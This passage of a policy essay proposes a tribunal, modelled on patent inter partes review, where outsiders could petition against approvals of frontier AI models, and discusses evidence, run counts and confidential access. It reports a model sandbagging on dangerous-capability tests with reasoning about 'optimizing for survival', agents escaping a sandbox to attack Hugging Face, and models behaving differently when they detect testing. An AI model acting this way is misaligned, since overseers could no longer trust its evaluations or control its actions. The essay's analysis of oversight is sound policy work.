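Letting anyone file allows challenges from people who don't care about the patent itself. In February 2015 the hedge-fund manager Kyle Bass began filing IPR petitions against drug patents through companies called the Coalition for Affordable Drugs. Bass could profit by betting that the patent owners' shares would fall. On the day he filed the first petition, against a patent on a multiple sclerosis drug, shares in the drug's maker, Acorda, fell by nearly 10 per cent.

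Celgene, another target, asked the Board to dismiss the petitions against it as an abuse of process. The Board refused in September 2015, reasoning that profit motivates almost every patent and almost every challenge to one. It later held claims in two Celgene patents unpatentable, and the Federal Circuit upheld the decisions in 2019. The patents covered ways of controlling who receives thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. Other petitions in the campaign failed, including the first ones against Acorda.

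So a greedy petitioner can be right, but Acorda's shares fell before anyone had checked the petition, which is harder to defend. An accusation that a model endangers thousands of people could do far more damage to a listed AI developer, even if the tribunal dismissed it three months later. Keeping petitions secret until the tribunal decides whether to open a review would remove most of the short-seller's opportunity to profit, but it would also hide any real danger from the public during those months.

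In March 2021 a Texas jury ordered Intel to pay VLSI Technology $2.18 billion for infringing two patents. OpenSky Industries was formed within two months. It petitioned against one of the patents, largely by copying an Intel petition that the Board had declined to take up because Intel's trial was near. After the Board opened a review, OpenSky offered to undermine its own case if VLSI paid. It had also asked Intel for money.

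In October 2022 Kathi Vidal, the Director of the Patent Office, found that OpenSky had abused the process. She put Intel, which had joined the review, in charge of the challenge, and later ordered OpenSky to pay about $413,000 towards VLSI's legal costs. In May 2023 the Board found the challenged claims unpatentable.

Vidal's approach would suit AI approvals well. If a petitioner turns out to be an extortionist, the tribunal can punish it and still find out whether the model is dangerous. But someone else then has to argue the case. Intel volunteered because it had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, and a petition against a model might have no such volunteer. A public advocate on the tribunal's staff could take over instead.

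### How often the same patent comes back

The patent office says that about 54 per cent of all IPR petitions have been one of several against the same patent, and that the share has been lower since 2019 but still above 45 per cent. Patent owners often cite the 54 per cent figure, which is easy to misread because it is a share of petitions, not of patents. If ten patents drew one petition each and five drew two, half of the petitions would be one of several, but only a third of the patents would have faced more than one.

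The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for stronger patents, gives a more useful number. Its *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* reports that 35 per cent of petitions targeted a patent that an earlier petition had targeted. This figure combines repeat petitions by the same company with petitions by companies that a patent owner such as VLSI or Personal Audio has just sued for the first time. C4IP also cites a 2018 study in which 56 per cent of Apple's petitions attacked claims that Apple had challenged before. The share was over a third for each of the other four most frequent filers.

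C4IP puts the median cost of defending an electrical or computer patent against a petition at $350,000 up to the hearing and $500,000 through appeal, based on a survey with fewer than 30 responses for each stage. Defending against three petitions up to the hearing would therefore cost over a million dollars, which could ruin a company with one product. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top class would hardly notice that expense. It would object to repeat petitions because they tie up the staff who know the model, keep customers uncertain, and give a sound approval another chance of being overturned.

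### The safeguards, and a rival behind a front

A laboratory that wants to slow a competitor's release could pay a small research company to file a petition. IPR has several defences against this.

A petitioner must name every real party in interest, which roughly means anyone who controls the petition, pays for it or has it filed for their benefit. The Federal Circuit applied the rule to RPX, a company that clients pay to protect them from patent suits. In 2015 RPX challenged patents whose owner had sued one of RPX's clients, Salesforce. Salesforce had missed its own deadline to file a petition. In 2018 the court told the Board to look harder at who stood to gain. In 2020, five years after RPX filed, the Board decided that Salesforce was a real party in interest and ended the reviews.

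JD Supra's *2025 Post-Grant Annual Report* notes that the office now enforces disclosure more strictly. In March 2026 the Director cancelled several reviews because the petitioner had not proved that a foreign government was not a real party in interest, according to WilmerHale's April 2026 *PTAB/USPTO Update*. Such proof would be hard for a front company to provide, but nearly as hard for a charity with a thousand donors. For AI petitions, a rule requiring petitioners to name every funder above a set amount, and every laboratory they have a contract with, would be easier to check.

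Requiring challengers to identify themselves also deters people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Ex parte reexamination still allows anonymous requests. WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2026) for March explains that, since February 2026, a requester attacking a claim on which the Board has already ruled should state that it is not the earlier petitioner or anyone closely tied to it. The patent office has proposed going further and effectively ending complete anonymity. Law360's *USPTO Anonymous Reexam Proposal Spurs Concern, Praise* reports that patent owners approved, while industry and lawyers' groups objected. A whistleblower inside an AI laboratory has more to fear than most patent challengers. The tribunal could require challengers' names but withhold them from the developer, so that judges could identify anyone filing on a rival's behalf without revealing an employee's identity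 to their employer.

A deadline like the one in inter partes review would be less useful for AI approvals. That one-year limit starts when the patent owner serves the petitioner with a lawsuit, and a rival laboratory challenging an approval would have no such lawsuit. The limit would have to run from the approval itself, or from the day the petitioner's evidence first became available.

Filing fees deter the wrong people. A basic IPR has cost about $52,000 in official fees since January 2025, which a laboratory that spends billions on training could easily pay but an independent researcher could not.

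Estoppel bars a party from raising in a later proceeding what it raised, or reasonably could have raised, in an earlier one. In IPR it begins only once the Board has issued a final decision, and it binds the petitioner, the real parties in interest and their privies (those with a close legal tie to them). A rival could therefore file three petitions through three front organizations before the first decision, then use a fourth afterwards unless somebody proved the connection. Parties can also avoid estoppel without concealment. The patent office complains that losing petitioners go to court with a physical device "materially identical" to the publication they relied on before, and in *Ingenico* (2025) the Federal Circuit confirmed that the law allows such challenges.

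OpenSky's sanctions came to $413,000. That is little to pay for a three-month lead over a competitor, and a shell company may be unable to pay it. The tribunal could ask a petitioner without assets for a deposit, or make a named individual state under oath who is behind the petition, so that the individual would risk prosecution for lying.

All of these defences except the fee depend on knowing who is really filing. Barring rivals altogether would therefore make the problem worse, by giving them a reason to hide their identity. If a rival can file under its own name, the tribunal can at least allow for its motives, hold it to estoppel and collect any penalty.

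### One and done

In October 2025 the US Patent Office proposed a much blunter limit on repeat challenges. It calls the plan "One Challenge", as in USPTO (2025), and many lawyers call it "one and done". As the Federal Register notice sets it out, the Board could not open or continue an IPR in three situations:

- the petitioner has not promised to give up arguments about novelty and obviousness everywhere else, if the review opens
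- a court, the International Trade Commission or the patent office has already upheld a challenged claim, or the broader claim on which it depends, against such arguments
- one of those bodies will more likely than not rule on the claim before the Board's own deadline

The bar on challenging patent claims that have already survived one challenge would apply to everyone, including companies that took no part in the first case. The Director could make an exception in extraordinary circumstances, for instance if someone had brought the first challenge in bad faith to block later ones. New prior art, new expert testimony or a poor effort by the first challenger would not justify an exception.

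Under the proposed rule, the Board would probably have had to stop EFF's review of the podcasting patent because of the jury's verdict against CBS, even though EFF had played no part in CBS's defence.

The office argues that investors will not back an invention if its patent must be defended repeatedly, and that Congress never meant IPR to add a second dispute to one already in court. Supporters include Lamar Smith, who co-wrote the 2011 act, and Senators Chris Coons and Thom Tillis, according to the Innovation Alliance's *Comments in Support of the USPTO Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025). The patent lawyers' association AIPLA (2025) shares many of the goals but has concerns about the rules as drafted.

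Critics object most to binding people by a case they had no chance to argue. Sheppard Mullin's *USPTO's Proposed "One and Done" IPR Rule* describes a scenario in which the first challenger settles early, and the Board goes on to a final decision that binds everyone else after hearing mainly the patent owner's side. The rule would also reward owners who choose their first opponent carefully. Two patent lawyers make this point in Federal News Network's *USPTO proposes dramatic restrictions on patent challenges through inter partes review*, advising owners to consider suing smaller, less sophisticated companies first. This strategy would work only if the weak defendant fought on to a ruling, since a settlement before any decision would not trigger the bar on later challenges.

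The law professors who signed the letter with Public Citizen accept that refusing a late petition from a company that has just lost in court has some merit. They consider the rest unlawful, partly because the required promise would cover arguments that a petitioner cannot make in an IPR. Their objection to the Director's control over opening reviews is partly out of date, because panels have again decided whether petitions are strong enough since 16 November 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*).

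As far as is publicly known, the rule is not yet final. The office received more than 11,000 comments and sent a final text to the White House for review on 22 July 2026, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO's Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*. Nine days later the software trade group BSA (2026), writing for a coalition of manufacturers and technology firms, asked the White House to withhold approval. Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* describes dozens of meetings between White House officials and both sides. White House reviews of this kind can take about 90 days. McDermott's *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (2026) reports that, on 15 October, supporters were still pressing for a decision. Meanwhile, petitions fell from 327 in the third quarter of 2025 to 97 a year later, according to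 Gedlu and Mullin's *Why Fewer People Are Challenging Bad Patents* (2026).

Copying one-and-done for AI would be a mistake, even if it proves to be good patent policy. The prior art against a patent stops growing on the day the inventor applies, so later searches only find what already existed. Evidence about a model keeps growing after its approval, as researchers invent new jailbreaks and programmers build tools that make the model more capable. Under a rule with no exception for new evidence, one failed petition in the first month would block challenges based on anything people learned afterwards. A developer could also arrange for a friendly petitioner to lose, and later challengers would have to prove the collusion.

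Sheppard Mullin wants an exception for important new evidence even in patent cases. For AI, that exception would have to be the main rule. The tribunal could hear together all the petitions that arrive soon after an approval, and afterwards accept only those with evidence that nobody could have produced the first time. It would still have to decide what counts as new evidence. A jailbreak that rewords an old one is much like the device that matches the old publication, and the developer will argue that it isn't new. But if the reworded version gets past a safeguard that the tribunal relied on when it upheld the approval, the petitioner has shown something that the first case did not settle.

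## Deciding what may be contested, and on what evidence

An IPR panel compares a patent claim, whose wording is fixed, with documents that were public before the inventor applied. But a regulator who approves a frontier model predicts from tests of one version that the model will behave acceptably for everyone who uses it later. After approval, the developer updates the model, customers connect it to new tools, and attackers try things that no tester thought of. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

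The July text of the FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition would not cover a new method of attack, which can make a model more dangerous without any modification.

A petitioner also needs to know exactly what the regulator predicted, because nobody can test the bare statement that a model is safe. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, each requirement has its own experiment. An approval could likewise list numbered findings, each giving the model version tested, the tools the model had and the result. Petitioners could then challenge findings one at a time, as they do with patent claims.

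### Four grounds

A law could let a petitioner argue any of four things:

| Ground | Invented example | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator misread its file | The developer reported 30 failures in 1,000 runs and the decision records three | Inter partes review |
| The developer's evidence was false or incomplete | The developer left out a test that the model failed | Inter partes review in part |
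| New evidence shows a capability or failure that the approval assumed absent | A longer test shows that the model can do what a short one suggested it could not | Product recall, usually |
| Someone is breaking a condition of the approval | The developer has switched off a monitoring system it promised to run | Product recall |

If the regulator misread its file or relied on false evidence, the approval was wrong when it was issued, like a patent that the office should have refused. A recall deals with a product already on sale that turns out to be dangerous or doesn't match its specification, and the maker may only have to repair it. Breaking a condition of the approval is much like the problems that lead to a recall, since the approval itself may have been sound.

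New evidence can show that an approval was wrong from the start or that it has become outdated. If a researcher invents a better test and runs it on the approved version, the result shows what the model could do all along, much as the CNN thesis showed what the public already knew in 1996. If the danger comes from a tool built after the approval, the regulator made no mistake and the case is closer to a recall. The distinction affects the remedy, because a tribunal might cancel an approval that was wrong from the start but only add a condition to an outdated one.

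Misreadings are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which the company published with a coding model in February, describes tests and safeguards. Its text states that an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, solved a practice attack called Leaked Token, but the results table shows that this model failed and GPT-5.2-Codex passed. Nothing important depended on the error, but a regulator could copy a similar one into an important finding.

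A petitioner who shows that a developer's evidence was false should not also have to prove dishonesty. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bans misleading statements by developers but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. That exception makes sense for fines, but it should not preserve an approval, because a model is equally dangerous whether the developer lied about a test or made an honest error in it.

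The FRONTIER Act bill already includes grounds similar to three of these, although they apply to private assessors (IVOs). Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO must lose its licence if its plan for assessing models was materially misleading, if new technology has made its methods obsolete, or if it departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.

### What could replace printed publications

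IPR limits challengers to patents and printed publications, so disputes are decided mostly on documents. A tribunal for AI approvals could get most of the same benefit by limiting evidence to reproducible test results, developers' system cards, and incident reports.

A test result would need enough detail for a stranger to repeat it. The petitioner should file:

- the exact version of the model, and the date of the test
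- the tasks, the settings, the tools and the time allowed
- a record of every run, including the ones that went against the petitioner
- the scoring method, so that others can score the same records again

Published results seldom meet this standard. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The regulator would also have to keep an unaltered copy of each version it approves, because otherwise nobody might be able to repeat a petitioner's test after the developer retires the model.

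System cards are useful because a developer can hardly dispute its own account of its model, but they vary in how much a challenger can use. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. A petitioner cannot contradict that comparison without knowing the rates behind it, and even if it is correct, the newer model may still not be safe enough.

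Outsiders in California can make little use of incident reports, though these should be the best evidence because they describe what a model did outside a test. California's SB 53 exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, and it doesn't require developers to report many incidents at all. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

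Few people defend the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, says it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI opposed SB 53 at first but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

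Without official reports, even state governments rely on the press. In a multistate letter to OpenAI about the attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. A tribunal could reasonably open a review because of a news report, but it should want the underlying records before overturning an approval.

### A complaint built on public documents

SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while giving the government power to check companies' claims. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has used some of that evidence to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

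*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the watchdog, Midas, made its first accusation within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Midas read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with that rating, to guard against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

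OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

A tribunal could have settled what the framework meant by reading it, as the patent judges settled the meaning of "episode". It would have been harder to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. Midas argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

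The card contains more evidence for that argument. OpenAI wrote that the cyber test results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and reported that CAISI, the federal testing body, had seen the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But a model can improve without reaching the level at which safeguards become necessary, and OpenAI had not settled where that level was. A challenger could probably have opened a review with this evidence but not won it.

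Midas made a simpler accusation in September, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier in every category, but Midas pointed out that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

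OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It also said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had used that framework to assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. But Midas said the framework has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI had published no assessment of that risk.

The September accusation is much easier to judge than the February one because anyone can check whether a document contains a rating. But a missing rating proves only that OpenAI did not publish one there. The company may have assigned tiers privately, so Midas would have to show that OpenAI had a duty to publish them. SB 53 gives Midas some support, since it requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment with a new model, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

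Neither accusation has led to a publicly known penalty under SB 53. Only the state attorney general can seek one, up to $1 million per violation, and in February that office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The office did pursue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for evidence in late September, and the state sued on 16 November.

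The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but its accusation that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies is close to what Midas had been arguing since February. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the state "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

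Midas had evidence that a tribunal could have weighed, but nobody was obliged to respond to it. Under IPR's timetable, Midas would have learned by about August whether its February complaint deserved a full review.

### How many runs are enough

Midas relied on OpenAI's documents and did not need to test the models. A petitioner who runs tests must account for the chance that a model succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next.

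The number of attempts a petitioner needs depends on what the regulator found. One genuine success refutes a finding that a model cannot do something, but to challenge a finding that the model does it in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, the petitioner has to run hundreds of attempts and count the successes.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show how much the rule for counting a pass matters. In one exercise, the model had 16 attempts at each of 15 simulated attacks on a computer network, and passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass such a scenario 56 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Sixteen failures in a row are also weak evidence of safety, because they are consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 17 per cent.

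Summary figures can mislead too. OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a pass rate of 47 per cent across the 15 scenarios in the same exercise, but that figure counts four scenarios with no result in the table as failures. The model passed seven of the 11 scenarios that have a result, or 64 per cent.

Another test covered 34 web-security challenges with three attempts at each. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and its predecessor 87, a difference of about three successes in a hundred attempts, which could easily be luck.

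The choice of test can matter more than the number of runs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's exercise but solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular. A developer seeking approval would prefer to cite Irregular's result, while a challenger would prefer OpenAI's. The tribunal could require each side to register its tests before running them and to file all the results, so that neither could withhold unfavorable ones.

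The tribunal also cannot insist on accepted methods, because that would exclude most evidence about the worst dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would be fairer to let petitioners use any kind of test that the regulator accepted from the developer. A petitioner with a new kind of test could first show that it gives sensible results on models whose abilities are already known.

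The same principle would help when a petitioner has tested a slightly different version of the model. Irregular and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, both tested a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and outside testers checked one of its safeguards using earlier models. OpenAI thought the later changes were unlikely to affect the safeguard results much. If a regulator accepts that argument from a developer, the developer should not be able to dismiss a petition merely because the petitioner tested a slightly different version. It should have to explain why the difference matters, or let the tribunal repeat the test on the frozen copy.

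### When a model may know it is being tested

More runs do not help if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. It may act more safely when there are signs that it is being watched. It may also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, deliberately underperforming on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low overall rates of covert deception, so these results don't discredit every test of the model, but they do mean that a poor score on a dangerous skill is not firm evidence that the model lacks the skill.

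A model's genuine success at a task is much harder to explain away than a failure, because a model cannot fake an ability it doesn't have. This favours petitioners who claim that a model is more capable than the regulator believed.

Claims about how a model tends to behave are harder for both sides to prove. A developer can answer a report that its model tried to deceive a user in a staged scenario by arguing that the model recognised the scenario as artificial and played along. A petitioner can likewise discount perfect behaviour in the developer's own tests by arguing that the model recognised it was being observed. Because these arguments could be used to dismiss almost any result, the tribunal should require evidence from whichever party makes them. That party could cite the model's written reasoning if it mentions a test, or run the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test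 and one that looks like ordinary work, and show that the results differ.

OpenAI already adjusts for refusals, one visible form of underperformance. On a set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to give a full answer 30 per cent of the time, which lowered its score. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts such refusals as correct answers. A regulator could adopt this rule for capability tests, but it wouldn't catch a model that gives wrong answers on purpose.

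The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion avoids many reports about laboratory experiments, but a petition route should not copy it, because a well-designed experiment may be the only warning before a model deceives someone in real use.

### A model petition

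The petition below is an illustration, and its model, people and numbers are invented. It is short because the test records would go in exhibits.

> **Petition to reconsider the approval of Heron 4**
>
> Dr A. Rowe, an independent security researcher, challenges finding 12 of the approval of Heron 4, version 4.2, on the ground that new evidence shows a capability the approval assumed absent. The regulator found that the model cannot complete a multi-step attack on a practice network without human help, and therefore allowed release without identity checks. The model had failed all 160 attempts, 16 at each of ten scenarios, with a limit of four hours per attempt. The petitioner used the same version, scenarios and tools but allowed 40 hours per attempt, and the model succeeded in 11 of 160 attempts, spread over three scenarios. With the four-hour limit, it again failed all 160. The approval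 lets customers run sessions of up to 72 hours. Exhibit A gives the version number, settings and tools, Exhibit B contains records of all 320 attempts, and Exhibit C contains the scoring program. Scenario 6, in which the model succeeded in seven of 16 attempts, is the quickest to check. A second laboratory repeated it and recorded six successes in 16. Nobody was defending the practice networks, so these results do not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. The petitioner asks the regulator to set aside finding 12 and, until the developer repeats the test with the longer limit and the regulator makes a new finding, to limit sessions to four hours for customers who have not proved their identity. The petitioner does not ask for the model's withdrawal. A university grant paid for the tests, and no AI developer has funded or directed this petition.

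The second set of 160 attempts matters most. Because Rowe got the same result as the regulator under the regulator's conditions, the developer cannot easily blame faulty equipment or a different version of the model. The two sides would argue only about whether the extra time is realistic, and the approval itself allows sessions longer than 40 hours.

The developer would probably rely on the sixth paragraph and argue that success against an undefended network is weak evidence about real attacks. OpenAI gives a similar caveat about its own network exercise. But Heron's regulator used those undefended networks to conclude that the model was safe to release without identity checks. The developer would have to explain why they were realistic enough to support the approval but not to show that the model is dangerous.

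## Giving challengers access to confidential evidence

The petitioner in the Heron 4 example needed no confidential evidence, because the approval stated the test conditions and any customer could run the model. EFF needed none either, but other challengers would. A challenger can't show that a regulator misread its file without seeing the file, or that a developer left out a failed test without learning which tests the developer ran. Publishing more would only partly solve this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential.

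If a tribunal considered only public evidence, a developer could protect an approval by keeping the evidence for it secret. But making every file public would reveal the developer's methods to rivals and might show criminals a working attack. The tribunal therefore has to decide who may read each document, when, and what they may do with it.

### Three kinds of secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Government testing also involves classified information.

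Disclosing a trade secret harms its owner when a competitor uses it. An academic or a lawyer can read it without causing harm if they don't pass it on or use it in later work for a rival. Trade secrets also lose value as the rest of the industry catches up, so the tribunal could unseal many of them after a year or two.

Hazardous information can do damage no matter who has it. It includes the exact wording that gets past a model's safeguards, or a model's correct answer to a question about making a pathogen. Every extra reader or copy adds some risk, even if all the readers are honest. The wording may become harmless once the developer repairs the safeguard, but the answer about the pathogen will stay dangerous.

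The tribunal could not by itself give a researcher access to a classified test. The researcher would also need a security clearance and an official need to know, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court treated the grant of clearances as a matter for the executive branch.

A single test record can contain a score that is safe to publish, a method that is a trade secret, transcripts that are hazardous, and a classified threat assessment that explains why the score matters. The tribunal should therefore seal individual passages rather than whole documents, and state which kind of secret each passage contains.

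### Why the patent rules are not enough

The file of an inter partes review is public by default. A party that wants to keep a document confidential files it with a motion to seal, and the document stays sealed while the Board considers whether there is good cause. The Board can then issue a protective order, which limits who may read the document and how they may use it. Under the Board's fairly relaxed standard order, in-house lawyers on the other side can usually read the sealed material. According to the Board's practice guide, sealed documents normally become public 45 days after the case ends unless a party has them removed from the file, and parties should expect the Board to publish whatever it relies on in a decision.

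These rules rarely cause difficulty because the cases are decided on prior art, which is public. Parties mostly seal documents about side issues, such as sales figures that a patent owner offers as evidence that its invention was not obvious, or contracts that show who paid for a petition. In an AI case, the most important document would often be confidential, and publishing whatever the tribunal relied on could be dangerous.

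Timing is a bigger problem, because a patent challenger can demand documents from the other side only after the Board opens a review. Under the same rule, a challenger to an AI approval might never get a review opened, and so never see the evidence it needs.

### Reading the file before filing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets outsiders see sensitive documents before they file objections to a reactor licence. Under its standard access order, a person who wants a hearing has 10 days from the official notice to request the documents. The request must explain the person's interest in the case and why the public version is not enough to write a specific objection. The commission's staff then have 10 days to decide whether the person would probably have standing and needs the material. If they agree, the person can read the documents after signing a non-disclosure agreement, and has 25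 days to file objections based on them. If the staff refuse, the person has five days to take the matter to a judge.

The rules are stricter for safeguards information, which includes details of how a plant defends itself against attack. Anyone who wants to read it must be fingerprinted and pass a criminal-record check, and the commission must find them trustworthy.

Most of this would transfer well to AI approvals, though the test of standing would not. The 10-day limit would also cause trouble if it ran only from the approval, since a researcher may have no reason to look at the file until months later. It could instead run from the day the researcher obtained the new evidence.

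The commission can still refuse access. A California group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted to contest the commission's finding that a terrorist attack on stored nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant would do no significant environmental harm. The group asked for a closed hearing where it could examine the sensitive analysis behind the finding. The commission refused, and in 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. An AI statute that merely allowed the tribunal to grant access could leave petitioners in the same position, so the statute would have to specify when access must be granted.

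### Lawyers who may not tell their clients

The US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe US patents, routinely handles trade secrets. Under its protective orders, normally only outside lawyers and outside experts may read the other side's confidential documents, which excludes in-house lawyers and engineers. Each reader signs the order, and a party can object to an expert before that person sees its documents. The commission can reprimand lawyers who break the rules or bar them from practising before it. It regularly publishes summaries of breaches, many of which involve carelessness, such as filing a "public" version of a document with the confidential text still in it.

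Under such an order, a rival laboratory could petition against a model without its own researchers learning how the developer trained it. The main risk would be its outside experts, because few people understand frontier training well and many of them have worked for a laboratory or hope to. The tribunal could bar an expert from working for a competitor on the same subject for a year or two after the case. Patent courts similarly bar lawyers who read an opponent's technical secrets from drafting patents in that field.

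Such an order gives much less protection when the information is hazardous, because a careless public filing could permanently release a working attack. The tribunal should keep that material in a secure reading room, let very few people in, and give nobody a copy.

Classified evidence has to be reviewed by someone who already has a security clearance. In Britain, some immigration and national security cases include closed hearings that neither the person concerned nor their lawyer may attend. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, attends in their place, reads the secret evidence and argues against it. After reading it, the advocate may not discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court agrees. US courts have used a less restrictive version for detainees at Guantánamo Bay, whose own cleared lawyers may read classified evidence but not share it with their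 clients.

Special advocates have had some successes. In 2006 one who happened to be acting in two terrorism cases noticed that the government had given contradictory accounts of the same passport. But advocates have complained for years that they cannot ask their clients to explain the confidential evidence, and that in practice they can rarely call their own expert. In *AF (No 3)* (2009) the House of Lords eased the first problem by holding that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must be told enough of the case against them to give their advocates useful instructions.

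The shortage of experts would matter even more in a dispute about an AI model. A barrister reading a classified test report without technical help might not notice that the testers had allowed too little time. The barrister would need a security-cleared technical adviser, and the petitioner would need to brief them both before they read any classified material.

### Publishing by default

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) avoids part of the access problem by publishing much of its file. Under a 2014 policy, once the agency has decided on a new medicine, it posts the company's clinical reports online. The company must remove details that could identify patients. It may also ask to black out commercially confidential passages, but it has to justify each one, and the agency decides. In the first year, the agency released about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines, and about one page in 10,000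 had a commercial redaction.

Outsiders have used such reports to reassess a drug's benefits. Before the policy took effect, researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent years obtaining the full trial reports on the flu drug Tamiflu. In 2014 they concluded that it shortened symptoms in adults by less than a day, and that the trials did not show that it reduced hospital admissions. Governments had stockpiled the drug partly to prevent serious illness.

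The policy depends on staff, though. The EMA suspended most publication in late 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed only in 2023.

A regulator of AI models could publish the scores, the number of attempts, the time limits and the rules for counting a success. Petitioners would then need special access much less often. The regulator would still have to withhold more than the EMA does, because a clinical trial report rarely helps anyone cause harm and a full report on an AI model's tests is more likely to.

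### Redactions and written reasons

The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act gives developers more room to redact than that. It requires an IVO's report on a developer to be made public within 30 days, but allows redactions reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, privacy or the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category worries me mainly because it is broad.

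 A safeguard is itself a risk-prevention mechanism, so a developer could redact the very passages that a petitioner would most want to dispute.

The bill does require the public version to describe and justify each redaction. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full report in private. Nobody else can ask for that review. Outsiders usually request government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the bill exempts the reports and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives. A petition route added to this bill would need its own rule on access, and the simplest change would be to let a petitioner ask for the same review of a redaction.

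Outsiders know even less about the government's present testing programme. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants every decision to come with a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard. The government could make only narrow redactions for national security, and the developer could appeal to another authority. Specific technical findings would stay classified, but the existence, length and outcome of a review would not. De Mooy compares this to export controls, under which the government has published the performance thresholds that trigger a review but kept its assessment methods secret.

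De Mooy argues that developers need written reasons because they cannot challenge a decision they don't understand. An outside petitioner needs them at least as much. The regulator could write its reasons from the start as a public decision with a confidential annex and, where necessary, a classified one. That would be easier than redacting one long document after someone has challenged the decision.

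### Testing the model itself

Some evidence can be obtained only by testing the model. A petitioner may want to test a version without safeguards, to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them, or a version that the developer uses only internally. A sensible tribunal would not give either version to an unknown outsider.

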